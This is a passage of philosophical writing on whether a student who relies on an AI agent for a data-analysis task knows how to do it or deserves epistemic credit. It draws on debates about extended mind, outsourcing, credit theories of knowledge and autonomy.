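The student's case is different on either account. Neil has learned what the Eyeborg's sounds mean and chooses the colours for the museum himself, whereas an AI agent could do the whole of task (b) for the student.

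### Knowing how to do everything

Suppose the student has an agent that opens the data file, chooses the test, runs it and writes the defence. She only has to paste in the assignment, and the result is right every time. She now has a reliable ability to produce correct analyses, based partly in her and partly in the tool. If that is enough for know-how, she has known how to analyse data, prove theorems and translate Hungarian since the day she opened her account.

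Rupert's phone directory objection to extended beliefs also applies to know-how. Carter and Czarnecki avoided the original objection by not extending beliefs, but abilities can multiply in the same way.

Carter and Andrada could reply that their principle applies only to someone who can *analyse data*, and that this student can only *get an analysis*. The distinction is sensible, but the principle would then need an account of when a tool's work counts as part of what its user does, and it doesn't contain one. They recognise the risk of being too permissive. They allow something external to be part of the basis of a skill only if the skill characteristically uses it and the parity principle would count it as part of a cognitive process. This excludes a desk or a power cable, but it's hard to see how it excludes an AI agent, because if choosing a test and checking for extreme values went on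 in someone's head, we would certainly call it thinking.

Imagining the agent inside her head doesn't help much. Suppose that part of her brain produced a finished analysis whenever she wanted one, and she had no idea how. Some people would call her a prodigy, while others would say that she doesn't know how to analyse data and merely has something in her head that does it for her. We can't use the parity principle to decide between these verdicts, because to apply it we must already know which abilities inside the head are know-how.

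Palermos's requirement of two-way feedback would exclude a student who pastes in the question and copies the answer, but not one who types "make it better" twenty times. The second student and the tool affect each other, but she may understand no more statistics at the end than at the beginning.

### Who catches the mistakes?

Andrada (2022) makes the general form of this objection in *Extending knowledge-how*. She argues that Carter and Czarnecki's account doesn't properly distinguish extended know-how from outsourcing, which is getting a task done through someone or something else's competence. She considers distinguishing the two by how the person and the device divide the tasks, but finds this unsatisfactory too.

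Counting the tasks a person does without a tool can mislead us about whether she has know-how. A professional statistician may leave every calculation to her software. A student may type in all 40 readings by hand, label the columns, format the report, and leave only the choice of test to her tool. The student does more of the work than the statistician, but she has a weaker claim to know how to analyse data.

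Andrada proposes that know-how extends when the *hybrid ability*, the ability that the person and the device have together, is *self-regulated*. She draws on anti-intellectualist ideas and cognitive psychology. Ryle's map-reading recruit, who corrects his own mistakes, is a good example of self-regulation. In task (b), self-regulation would include noticing that the tool has entered one patient twice, changing the plan when two patients miss their second visit, and becoming suspicious of a p-value of 0.30 when nearly every patient's pressure has fallen.

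*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction about learning with AI. It describes a student who has a language model draft her argument, improves the phrasing, and hands in fluent work that scores well on surface quality. She regulates the prose but not the argument. According to the paper, handing over routine work is generally harmless, but handing over the generating and regulating that a student is supposed to learn threatens her lasting understanding. The paper is about learning rather than the nature of know-how, but its distinction supports Andrada's suspicion that the *amount* of work a person hands over isn't what matters.

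Checking a tool's output can be demanding. *Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, defines "verification" as evaluating the output against evidence, reasoning, the task's requirements and alternative interpretations. A student who doesn't know what a paired test is for can't do much of that. She can ask the tool to check its own output, but then she has delegated the checking too.

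Andrada's test faces a difficulty because many AI agents run their own code, read the error messages and fix the faults. If the test requires only that the *combined* ability be self-regulated, the copying student may pass because the tool does all the regulating. The test has to require that the person do some of the regulating herself.

But it can't require her to do all of it. A statistician doesn't check her software's square roots, and a pilot leaves many small corrections to the autopilot. A reasonable standard is that the student can notice and correct the kinds of mistake that matter most in the activity. For task (b), these include using the wrong test or drawing a conclusion that the data don't support, but not a rounding error in the sixth decimal place.

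By this standard, the student who works back and forth with her tool knows how to do as much of the analysis as she can supervise. The student who has relied on it for years without checking its output does badly because she repeats its mistakes, even though she may use it quickly and effortlessly.

### Know-how through someone else's skill

Andrada treats outsourcing as falling short of extended know-how, but Zhang (2023), in *Practical knowledge without practical expertise*, argues that a person can know how to do something *by* outsourcing it. In Zhang's example, Simon has a stomachache and no medical knowledge. He goes to a hospital, where a doctor diagnoses and treats his gastric ulcers, and he soon recovers. According to Zhang, Simon knew how to cure his stomachache all along, because he knew he could go to a hospital.

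Zhang counts a person's knowledge of how to do something as outsourced if it consists in someone else's expert knowledge of how to do the same thing, and she knows how to turn to that expertise successfully to do it. Simon can meet this definition without becoming a doctor if he can find a competent one, perhaps by looking at titles and track records, and understands that the treatment is what will cure him. He doesn't need to use hospitals regularly or even like them, so Zhang doesn't think the doctor's skill becomes part of Simon's mind.

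Zhang points out that Simon meets the usual conditions on both sides of the debate. He can reliably get rid of his stomachache. He also knows that going to a hospital is a way to do so, and he thinks of it practically, since he can make an appointment and describe his symptoms. People sometimes count this as knowing how, too. If Simon's mother asks whether he knows how to cure his stomachache, he can answer that he is going to see a doctor, because she is probably worried about his health and not testing his medical knowledge.

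The natural objection is that Simon knows only how to get help. Zhang replies with the case of Sam, who has a disease that medicine has not yet identified. Sam knows how to ask a doctor for help as well as Simon does, but he doesn't know how to recover, so Simon must know more than how to ask. This is a good reply to the objection as stated, but a critic could say that Simon also knows how to get himself cured, which Sam doesn't, and that this still isn't knowing how to cure a stomachache.

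Zhang answers by distinguishing acts from tasks. Winning a war is a task, but there is no single act of winning one. A marshal does it by making plans, spreading misinformation and so on. On this view, fulfilling a task means bringing about a certain state of affairs by whatever means. If the task is to get Simon's stomachache cured, having a doctor cure it is one way to do it.

This could make know-how far too easy to have, so Zhang adds a restriction. Suppose a beginner at chess can get a master to play Garry Kasparov and win. The beginner knows how to bring about Kasparov's defeat, but not how to beat him at chess, because beating him would require the beginner to play. Zhang also says that a student who gets other people to do her homework is not *doing* her homework.

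This restriction matters for task (b), which is meant to test whether the student can analyse data herself. On Zhang's view, the copying student knows how to bring about a correct analysis, but it doesn't follow that she knows how to analyse data. Someone who says she knows only how to get help could accept nearly all of this, and might object only to calling what she has knowledge of how to do the task.

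Zhang also considers Chloe, who is asked in a history test for the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. She doesn't know it, so she secretly texts a friend, who replies "1603". Zhang accepts that Chloe knew how to answer the question before she sent the text, although she didn't know the answer. Zhang thinks know-how can be outsourced in this way but knowledge of when or where cannot, unless the extended mind thesis is true. Methods combine into longer methods, so going to a doctor and the doctor's treatment together make up one way to cure a stomachache. Places don't combine like that, so a tourist who knows she can ask for directions at the station doesn't yet know where Sacré-Cœur is. Similarly, the student may know how to get task (a) answered correctly without knowing which test is right.

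It's not clear that Zhang's definition applies to an AI tool, because it requires the source of help to have expert *knowledge*. The doctor has such knowledge, but whether the tool has any is disputed. Zhang allows the expertise to come from something other than an individual, such as instructions on the internet, so one could say that the student draws on the expertise of the statisticians whose writing was used to train the model. This is plausible for the standard steps of a t-test, but less plausible for a judgment about her 20 patients that no statistician has made.

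Zhang's comparison with ordinary tools is easier to apply. When a skilled archer hits the target, the main explanation is usually her skill rather than her bow. When Simon recovers, the main explanation is the doctor's skill. An agent that does all of task (b) is much more like the doctor than the bow.

### Understanding what one is doing

In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), J. Adam Carter argues that know-how takes more than the ability he and Czarnecki had required. He considers a man with a chip in his skull that causes him to make a particular chess move without knowing why. Carter denies that the man has know-how, even if the chip is reliable, because the mechanism behind the move isn't the man's own.

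Tweedt's review of *Autonomous Knowledge* explains that a person makes a mechanism her own only if it responds to reasons, so that she would act differently if she had good reason to. She must also reasonably see herself as the source of what it does and as a fair target for attitudes such as praise and blame. *Skills and savoir-faire* summarises Carter's position as the view that a person who knows how to do something has both a reliable ability to do it and a certain intellectual grasp of the method by which she succeeds.

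The copying student can't reasonably see herself as the source of the analysis. But she can fairly be blamed if it is wrong, because she chose to hand it in and would have no excuse. So being responsible for an analysis is not the same as knowing how to do one.

It is less clear what she would have to understand about the tool. A realistic requirement is that she know which kinds of analysis it does well and what its mistakes look like. She surely doesn't have to know how a language model chooses a test, since even its developers can't fully explain that.

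Carter allows people to acquire this over time. Someone who has had an implant from birth, unlike someone who received it yesterday, has had the chance to learn when it misfires, so she can rely on it as other people rely on their natural faculties. The student's years of using her tool don't help her, because time matters to Carter as a chance to calibrate and monitor a device, and she has done neither.

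Tweedt objects that a device could produce the required attitudes by itself. The chip could make the chess player see himself as the source of his moves and give him reasons for thinking so. Tweedt suggests that Carter should require the player actually to be the source. He also doubts that owning a mechanism is separate from being skilled with it, since learning to calibrate a device and allow for its misfires looks like acquiring a skill. The student's case supports this doubt. When she spots the patient whom the tool has entered twice, she shows both that she is in charge of the analysis and that she is good at it, and it's hard to see these as separate achievements.

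Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, argues that Carter's account threatens to deny know-how to less sophisticated agents. A small child, for example, can know how to stack blocks without any view of why her method works. Robertson also argues that Carter's attempt to avoid this problem by drawing on Duncan Pritchard's work fails. *Skills and savoir-faire* argues that the requirement concedes too much to intellectualists and brings in their familiar problems. It recommends staying with standard anti-intellectualism.

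In a reply to Carter, Andrada objects that he requires autonomy of people whose performance depends on technological enhancement, but not of a child doing something in the ordinary way. She thinks that either all know-how should require autonomy or none should. She prefers the first option and argues that young children can still meet the requirement.

Instructors can easily introduce the same asymmetry. Suppose that one student uses an AI tool and has to explain why the paired test is right, while another works by hand and needs only a correct calculation to pass. The instructor may have a good reason, because watching a student calculate by hand already shows who did the work. But that is a reason to ask for more evidence of know-how from the student with the tool, and it doesn't show that know-how itself requires more of her.

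Löwenstein requires a person to understand only the activity itself, so the student would have to understand data analysis, not language models. This seems the better requirement because it explains how she can regulate the work. Someone who knows what a good analysis needs can recognise a bad one, whether it came from her tool, her textbook or her own calculation.

A person can have some of this understanding without the corresponding ability, as Pat the ski instructor does. In *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, Boylan (2024) similarly describes a teacher who can't ski and a skier, Killy, who both accurately think through what it would take to ski a slope. Boylan argues that "knows how" has two readings, only one of which implies ability. On the other reading, both the teacher and Killy know how to ski the slope. A student who can think through every step of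 an analysis but needs software for the arithmetic may likewise know how to do it in this sense. The copying student doesn't know how even in this sense, because she can't think the analysis through.

Andrada and Carter returned to the subject in 2025, in a paper on the problems that smart technologies raise for anti-intellectualists. According to *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* (2025), a reply to that paper, they ask what the relationship between an ability and the technology connected with it consists in, what norms apply to it and what people can know about it. The reply considers technologies meant to make people morally better, and suggests that the social and cultural setting also matters. Statistics is a good example. Statisticians now treat running a test in software as a normal part of analysing data, and few would say that a colleague outsourced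 her analysis because a computer found the standard deviation. They might come to see some of what AI tools do in the same way, which would change what counts as knowing how to analyse data.

### Learning how from the tool

The student might also learn from her tool how to do the analysis by herself. She would then keep the know-how after closing her laptop, and nobody would need to ask whether it extended into the tool.

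Philosophers disagree about whether a student can gain know-how just by being told. Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, points out that we learn a great deal from talking and listening without simply accepting what people say as true, and asks whether there is a useful notion of testimonial know-how. Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, counts Hawley among the sceptics and argues that in some easy cases someone gains know-how just by accepting what a speaker says.

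Suppose the student understands the paired t-test but can't find it in her statistics program, and the tool tells her to tick a box marked "paired". If she believes this, she knows how to run the test in that program, even without practice. Peet notes that several influential accounts of know-how have trouble with such cases. An anti-intellectualist could reply that she already had nearly all of the ability and lacked only one fact. She can't learn to judge extreme values just by being told a fact, and a beginner can't learn to float that way either.

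Hawley's observation suggests how the tool could help with that too. The student could make her own judgment about the extreme value, ask the tool for objections, and try again with another data set. She would be learning by practice, as Ryle thought people had to, rather than by accepting the tool's answers on trust. The tool's criticism might sometimes be bad, but she could still learn from working out why.

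### Verdicts on the three students

The accounts differ on whether the student knows how to carry out the analysis in task (b). The answers in the table apply when the tool is reliable and the student who has relied on it for years never checks its work.

| Account | She copies | She works back and forth | She has relied on it for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism, with all beliefs in the head | No | Yes, for the steps she knows and can think of practically | Only for steps she knows without the tool |
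| Intellectualism, with extended beliefs | No | Yes, for the same steps | Perhaps also for steps in her own notes |
| Carter and Czarnecki | Yes, if getting an analysis from the tool counts as being able to do one | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Andrada | No | Yes, for the parts she can monitor and correct | No |
| Zhang | She knows how to bring about a correct analysis, but not how to perform one | She knows how to bring one about and how to perform the parts she does herself | The same as when she copies |
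| Carter's later view | No | Yes, if she grasps why the method works | No, because she has not learned when the tool goes wrong |
| Löwenstein | No | Yes, as far as her own understanding guides the work | Only where her own understanding still guides it |
| Peet, on learning by being told | Only simple steps that she takes in and could do herself | The same, and she may learn more by practice | Only simple steps that she remembers |

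Andrada's test, combined with Löwenstein's requirement of understanding, gives the most plausible results. Jens can count as knowing how to paint with his glasses, but having an AI agent isn't enough to count as knowing how to prove theorems. Know-how can also be partial, since a student might be able to correct the tool's choice of statistical test but not its treatment of missing patients.

Know-how becomes harder to detect as tools improve. If the tool almost never makes a mistake, a student who would have caught one will hand in the same analysis as a student who would have missed it.

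## Who deserves credit for the right answer?

Some philosophers think that a person's own abilities matter for knowledge of facts as well as for know-how. In their view, the student's belief about the paired test counts as knowledge only if she deserves some credit for getting it right, even if the belief is true and comes from a good source.

### Skill and luck

Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, explains credit with the example of a bad archer, Franz, who shoots wide of a boar but hits it because a strong west wind carries the arrow. He took the shot, but he deserves no credit for the hit. On a *credit theory of knowledge*, a true belief is like a hit, and a person has knowledge only if she believes the truth because of her own cognitive abilities, such as eyesight, memory and reasoning. John Greco, Wayne Riggs and Ernest Sosa all defend versions of this theory.

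Epistemic credit depends on whether the ability is the person's own and explains her success, not on how much effort she made. Tomczyk (2021) points out in *Knower at Risk* that a genius who multiplies three-digit numbers effortlessly deserves no less credit than someone who struggles.

Greco's version, as Vaesen reconstructs it, requires a person's reliable cognitive faculties to be the *most salient* cause of her believing the truth, meaning the cause that stands out in the explanation. This handles many cases of luck. Suppose a man sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind a rock. His eyesight helped cause his belief, but it doesn't explain why the belief is true.

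Credit theories also explain why people care about knowledge and not just true belief. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark (2015) imagines a darts player who always hits the bull's-eye. If we learned that her dart steered itself, we would stop admiring her skill and have less idea how she would do with another dart. Similarly, when we call someone a knower, we tell other people when they can rely on her.

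### What Pritchard requires

A simpler theory, reliabilism, requires only that a belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In a 2010 paper, Duncan Pritchard argued that this is not enough. In his example, a man named Temp forms beliefs about the temperature of his room by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper always adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are reliably true, yet he doesn't know the temperature, because his success is due to the helper.

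Keith Lehrer's case of Mr. Truetemp involves no helper. A surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head that makes him think of the correct temperature. He doesn't know where these thoughts come from and never checks them. Tomczyk agrees with the usual verdict that he doesn't know the temperature, because his beliefs don't come from any ability of his. This is less obvious than in Temp's case, since Truetemp's beliefs at least follow the temperature.

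Pritchard considers two ways of requiring ability. The stronger one is that a person's success be *primarily* creditable to her. The weaker one is that it be creditable to her "to a significant degree". He prefers the weaker requirement because of people like Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. She seems to learn the way, although the stranger contributes more to her success than she does. But Jenny does contribute something, because she wouldn't ask an obvious tourist or believe an obviously false answer.

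Both versions also require the process behind the belief to be integrated into the person's cognitive character, which Tomczyk describes as all her cognitive abilities, innate and acquired. In Clark's summary, Pritchard treats innate and added abilities differently. A child can learn about her surroundings by sight without any idea why eyesight is reliable, but an adult who receives a new device should at first form a view about whether it is reliable and why. Pritchard also allows a less demanding kind of integration, in which the person would respond if the device's output conflicted with her other information. Even a device she doesn't know she has can become part of her cognitive character in this way over time.

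Otto does well by this standard. In Pritchard's version of the story, Otto realises his memory is failing, decides to keep a notebook, and makes sure he always has it with him. If his wife had set up the notebook and taught him to use it, it would be hard to say whether his success was primarily his own, but the success would still be his to a significant degree.

The student who works back and forth with her AI tool also has a good claim to credit, because she notices when its output conflicts with the data. The student who has relied on hers for years has a weaker claim, because time alone doesn't integrate a tool if its user wouldn't respond to such a conflict. The copying student could be like Jenny if she chose her tool sensibly and would reject an absurd answer. She probably couldn't tell a wrong choice of test from a right one, but Jenny couldn't recognise wrong directions either.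 Both depend on being in an environment where most answers are right.

If the copying student does know the answer, she deserves some credit for believing it, but not for working it out. Tomczyk similarly holds that when someone reads the answer to a sum off a calculator, nobody deserves credit for adding the numbers, because nobody added them. But someone who takes the drug Modafinil to concentrate and then does the sum in her head deserves the credit, because she added the numbers herself.

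### The baggage inspector

Vaesen argues that people's dependence on tools shows that strong credit theories are false. In his example, Sissi inspects luggage at an airport X-ray scanner. Dangerous objects are so rare that inspectors stop paying attention, and their performance drops by almost 50 per cent after half an hour. Newer scanners therefore add an occasional false image of an illegal object. When an inspector clicks on a suspected threat, a message appears only if it was a test. The false images keep Sissi alert, and she spots a bomb that she would have missed with the old scanner.

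Sissi has the same cognitive faculties whichever scanner she uses. Vaesen concludes that the new scanner is the most salient cause of her true belief. But she surely knows that there is a bomb in the suitcase, so knowledge can't require that the knower's own faculties be the most salient cause of the true belief.

Kelp (2011), in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, replies that what is most salient depends on what people are discussing. If they are comparing the two scanners, the new scanner stands out. If they take it for granted that Sissi has the new one and ask how she found the bomb, her own abilities stand out. The same shift would happen if a drug kept her alert, so the problem is not specific to tools. Kelp also describes Greco's solution, which is that when we ask whether someone knows something, we are usually looking for a good informant. We therefore care about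 how well Sissi can detect bombs now, not how she became so good at it.

In a second paper, also called *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, Kelp (2014) uses Sosa's account of competence to avoid appealing to salience. An archer is competent to hit a target only under suitable conditions, which include enough light, normal winds and a decent bow. A very heavy bow might exhaust her after 15 minutes, while a lighter one would let her shoot well for hours. With either bow, her hits display her competence as long as she isn't yet exhausted. Like the lighter bow, the new scanner lets Sissi use her competence for longer. The man who mistakes a dog for a sheep is not in suitable conditions for recognising sheep, so his true belief doesn't display competence.

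This is a good defence of Sissi, who still has to recognise the bomb herself, but it would be much less convincing for the copying student. She would be competent to choose a statistical test only if something else chose it for her. Vaesen describes a second Franz, who presses a button to fire a bow that a better archer has already aimed. The equipment works perfectly, but the hit doesn't show that Franz can shoot. Similarly, the tool replaces the student's ability to choose a test, although she still has to pick a source and understand its answer.

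Vaesen suggests saving part of the credit theory by requiring only that a person's faculties be an *important* cause of her success. This is close to Pritchard's weaker requirement and has the same problem. Eyesight is also an important cause of the man's belief about the sheep, so a complete definition of knowledge would need a further condition to exclude lucky true beliefs.

Vaesen's argument also assumes that the scanner isn't part of Sissi's mind. If it were, the abilities that explain her success would include what the scanner does, and she could take credit for them. Vaesen accepts this. So how much credit she deserves depends partly on what makes an ability hers.

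### What Sabinus owned

In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler approaches this question through a story from one of Seneca's letters. Calvisius Sabinus was a very rich Roman whose memory was so bad that he sometimes forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles or Priam. He bought slaves at great expense and had each of them memorise epic or lyric poetry. At dinner parties they waited at the end of his couch, and he asked them for verses to repeat, but he often failed to repeat them. He still believed that he knew whatever any of his slaves knew.

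Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that a person deserves epistemic credit for using a cognitive resource correctly if and only if the resource is his own. Sabinus's mistake was to think that buying a slave made the slave's memory his own in the relevant sense. According to Wheeler, a person owns a resource in this sense if and only if it is *functionally integrated* with the rest of his thinking. Wheeler also holds that a person can't have knowledge without such credit.

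Much depends on what counts as functional integration, and Wheeler doesn't give a full account of it. He borrows the general idea from Rupert, who holds that a person owns a mental state if it is a state of one of the mechanisms that make up her cognitive architecture. Rupert thinks these mechanisms are all in the body. Wheeler replies that Rupert puts too much weight on permanence and that a person's cognitive architecture can temporarily grow to include a tool. He suggests that something like Clark and Chalmers's trust and availability conditions might define integration.

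Memory seems to adjust to the tools people expect to have. Wheeler discusses a 2011 study in which Sparrow and colleagues had people type 40 trivia statements into a computer. People who thought the computer would delete the statements remembered more of them afterwards than people who thought it would save them. Asking people to remember the statements made no significant difference. In another experiment, people tended to remember where the computer had stored a statement when they didn't remember the statement itself. But these results don't show whether the computer was part of their memory, or whether they already knew the statements before looking them up.

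Wheeler also discusses a case by Ken Aizawa that is closer to the classroom. Otis skips all his organic chemistry classes, copies material from the textbook onto cards, smuggles them into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, he says the cards meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions, so he already knew what was on them. The tutor answers that Otis didn't use the abilities the exam was meant to test. Wheeler thinks Otis probably loses, because he hasn't used the cards long enough to integrate them. If he had relied on them regularly, he might have grounds for an appeal.

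The appeal assumes, as Wheeler makes explicit, that Otis needs some understanding to answer the questions correctly. This is plausible for cards, because he has to find the right one and apply it to the question. But an AI tool can also apply the material, so the student who copies its answer may be correct with almost no understanding of her own.

The copying student owns her AI tool much as Sabinus owned his slaves. She may pay for it and get answers from it, but it isn't integrated with the rest of her thinking. On Wheeler's account, she therefore deserves no credit for choosing the paired test, though she might still know that it is the right one. Wheeler allows that someone who looks up a fact on her phone, from a source she knows to be reliable, earns credit through her own perception and judgment. The student can earn credit in the same way if she has good grounds for trusting the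 tool.

The student who has relied on her tool for years is a harder case for Wheeler. If constant use and trust are enough for integration, she deserves credit for choosing the paired test, even though she does what the copying student does, only with less hesitation. Suppose that Sabinus had kept the same slaves beside him since childhood and had always consulted them without thinking. He might still have struggled to repeat a verse, and it would be odd to credit him with knowing the poems. Integration should therefore require more than habit, and it is sensible to add Pritchard's requirement that the person would respond to conflicts.

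### Trust and scrutiny

That addition makes it harder for a tool to be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers require her to trust the tool more or less automatically, but a responsible knower seems to need to check her sources. Clark notices that Pritchard has slightly changed the story of Otto, who simply uses his notebook in the original. In Pritchard's version, Otto knows his memory is failing and deliberately adopts the notebook to make up for it.

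Clark thinks this awareness matters. The more carefully Otto examines his notebook, the more it looks like equipment rather than part of him. But if he never examines it, he doesn't seem to deserve credit for what he gets from it. We could then have "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both".

One way to reduce the conflict is to put scrutiny before trust. Otto could test his notebook for a month and then start using it automatically. Tomczyk requires only that a person consciously accept an artificial aid as reliable at some point in her life. Clark agrees that a tool can become part of the mind after a period of conscious checking, but he doesn't think the checking is always necessary. He mentions Fred Adams's example of people who receive replacement lenses after cataracts and can trust their eyesight immediately.

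A single period of checking may be enough for a notebook, but it gives less protection with an AI tool. The tool may change when the company updates it, and it may do well on standard questions but badly on an unusual study design. A student who tested her tool on ten textbook examples would have little evidence that it could handle the blood-pressure data if two patients had missed their second visit.

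Clark himself answers that a person's brain can scrutinise a source without her being aware of it. He relies on *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. It also estimates how reliable each source is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. On a foggy day, for example, it gives less weight to sight. Clark argues that these estimates can serve the purpose that credit theorists had assigned to conscious checking.

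Clark illustrates this with a variation on Temp's case. The hidden helper now takes Wednesdays off, so the thermometer is unreliable that day. Temp2's computer shows the day each morning, and her brain gradually learns to associate the word "Wednesday" with bad readings. She begins to ignore the thermometer on Wednesdays without noticing that she distrusts it. If the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark thinks this is a genuine form of care about the truth. Otto's brain can assess the notebook in the same way, so Otto can use it without thinking about it and still have knowledge.

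This is a plausible answer for a notebook, but it works less well for an AI tool that makes fluent errors. Temp2's brain can learn because something distinguishes the bad days from the good ones and because bad readings have consequences. A wrong recommendation from an AI tool may read as smoothly as a right one, and the student may never discover the error. Suppose the tool gets one question in 20 wrong and she finds out about one error in ten. After 200 questions, she has received ten wrong answers and knows of one, which gives her brain very little evidence about when to distrust the tool.

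Her expectations could even make her miss an error. Clark describes an illusion in which the hollow back of a face mask appears to bulge outwards. People have seen so many ordinary faces that their brains override the visual evidence that this one is hollow. A student who has seen hundreds of confident, well-written and correct answers may likewise overlook the sentence in which the tool treats 20 patients as 40. This is only an analogy, since judging an argument is not much like seeing a face, but it shows that someone who weights sources by past experience can still miss an exception.

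The student can do better if she knows some statistics. The suspicious p-value of 0.30 might make her uneasy before she can say what is wrong with it. Clark's theory could explain how such unease arises without deliberate checking, but the unease would depend on what she has learned about data, not just on her experience of the tool.

Clark also sees a use for conscious scrutiny. If a calculator shows a number far from his rough estimate, he can ask whether the device is faulty or he mistyped something. But he calls such scrutiny "icing on the cake" when it comes to having a mind. He may be right about that, yet a student whose tool makes fluent errors often needs to check it deliberately to know that an answer is right. It seems better to let her check the tool and accept that it may not be part of her mind while she does.

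### Beliefs that someone else installs

J. Adam Carter thinks that beliefs an engineer installed in someone's head wouldn't be knowledge, because they bypass the person's own thinking. Such beliefs might seem to count as knowledge if knowledge doesn't require conscious scrutiny, and Carter thinks that allowing for extended knowledge raises this possibility. He therefore adds an *autonomy condition* to knowledge of facts, just as he requires a grasp of one's method for know-how.

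A belief fails Carter's condition if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or preempted her cognitive competences and, as a result, she can't easily enough give it up. Tomczyk explains that an autonomous belief must have a history free of this kind of compulsion. If a device secretly planted a belief about paired tests in the student's brain and left her unable to doubt it, that belief would fail the condition.

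A student who copies an answer from an AI tool normally reads it, understands at least the words and decides to accept it. She could also change her mind if her instructor told her it was wrong. Her belief can therefore be autonomous in Carter's sense even if she made no effort to check it. A student who has relied on her tool for years comes closer to failing Carter's condition for autonomy, but only if her reliance has both displaced her own judgment and made her unable to doubt what the tool tells her.

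In a reply in the journal *Inquiry*, Pritchard argues that knowledge doesn't need a separate autonomy condition, because credit theories, a type of virtue epistemology, already require knowledge to come from the person's own cognitive agency. An installed belief that bypasses her agency doesn't meet that requirement, even if the device that produced it is perfectly reliable. In *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard accepts that extended processes can produce knowledge but argues that intellectual virtue itself can extend only so far.

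Pritchard's other objection in *Inquiry* is that Carter's cases involve belief only in a loose, everyday sense. People call many different states beliefs, including delusions, but Pritchard thinks only a narrower kind of belief can amount to knowledge. If installed "beliefs" are not of that kind, any theory of knowledge can exclude them without adding a new condition. This argument is only as strong as the case for the narrower kind of belief. Someone who thinks the installed state guides reasoning and action in the usual way may well reject that case.

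The objection about agency is more useful for thinking about students because it emphasizes integration. Pritchard also thinks that Carter's condition puts too much weight on how a person acquired a belief. A belief that someone installed in her can become her own if she later integrates it with the rest of what she thinks. Suppose that a device makes the student believe that her data call for a paired test, and that she then learns why the test suits them. She now has her own reason for the belief and could give it up if she discovered that the readings came from different people. On Pritchard's view, she can then deserve credit for a belief that she did nothing to acquire.

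## Is the knower the student, the pair or the tool?

Asking whether a true belief can be credited to the student assumes that the belief is hers. That assumption needs defending when a tool supplies part of the thinking. When a woman with a prosthetic leg walks to the shop, the leg's movements are part of her walking, but she is the one who walks. We don't count the woman and the leg together as a second walker. Similarly, whose belief something is and what it consists of are separate questions. An AI tool could supply part of the student's knowledge without knowing anything itself or forming a joint knower with her.

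### Parts and owners

In Clark and Chalmers's example, the notebook entry is part of a belief, and Otto is the person who has the belief. Near the end of their paper they add that "Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system", so the notebook is part of Otto as well as part of his mind, but there is still only one believer. If they are right, the student who has kept her notes in the tool for years can know the rule about paired tests while her laptop is shut, and she is the one who knows it. The extended mind thesis does not support the further claim that the pair knows it.

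The philosopher Keith Harris suggests that an extended mind belongs to the larger system of person and tool, not to the person alone. If Otto+ is the system made up of Otto and his notebook, then perhaps Otto doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street until he looks, while Otto+ believes it all along. We wouldn't have to say that a man who carries a phone directory knows thousands of numbers, because that knowledge would belong to the larger system, much as a group can know more than any of its members. Otis, who smuggles cards into his chemistry exam, would know little chemistry, though Otis+ might know plenty. This view also fits the fact that a notebook compensates for Alzheimer's disease but doesn't cure it.

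If Otto and his notebook together form a thinker, Otto+, then there seem to be two thinkers, because Otto+ includes the whole of Otto. When Otto says "I'm going to the museum", both seem to be speaking, and it's unclear which of them "I" refers to. Miljana Milojevic argues that there is only one thinker. On her account, the man who uses the notebook is psychologically continuous with the man who had not yet bought it, so he is the same person with an extra part. The objection is that both Otto and Otto+ are continuous with the earlier man, and on Derek Parfit's criterion of personal identity, continuity that branches does not make anyone the same person. But the continuity branches only if Otto and Otto+ are two thinkers, which is the point in dispute.

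### Three tests for a knower

A candidate for knower should do well on at least some of three tests. The first is whether it *holds the belief*, so that the claim guides its reasoning when relevant. The second is whether it can *answer for the belief* by giving reasons, correcting mistakes and taking responsibility. The third is whether it *acts on the belief* in pursuit of its own ends. These tests do not define knowledge. A three-year-old can know where the biscuits are, holding the belief and acting on it, though she can hardly answer for it.

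The student is a fairly good candidate for the knower in all three of the ways she might use the tool. Once she has read and believed that her data need a paired test, the belief is hers, and she acts on it by handing in the answer. The three ways differ mainly in how well she can answer for that belief. If she copied, her instructor can fairly blame her for a mistake, but she can't say why the test is right. If she worked back and forth with the tool, she can also explain and correct the answer. So even the copying student may be a knower, but this leaves open whether the pair or the tool is one too.

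### What two can do together

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins studied how a navy ship's crew worked out its position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship took the bearings of landmarks and reported them by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. Nobody carried out the whole calculation, and Hutchins attributed the thinking to the team and its instruments. Brown defines this approach, *distributed cognition*, as the theory that one can fruitfully analyse activities between "one or more people" and their artefacts as cognitive, just as psychologists analyse processes within one person. This definition allows for a single student with a laptop.

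However, a process can be spread over a team without the team knowing anything. The sailor at the chart knows where the ship is as soon as the lines cross, and can tell the captain. Palermos (2020), in *Epistemic Collaborations*, tries to show that some groups are knowers in their own right. In one of his examples, from the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues, a guest asks a married couple, Rudy and Lulu, where they got the stuffed goose on their mantelpiece. Rudy remembers British Columbia, Lulu remembers a lake, Rudy remembers fruit stands, and Lulu finally comes up with the name, Peachland, which possibly neither would have remembered alone.

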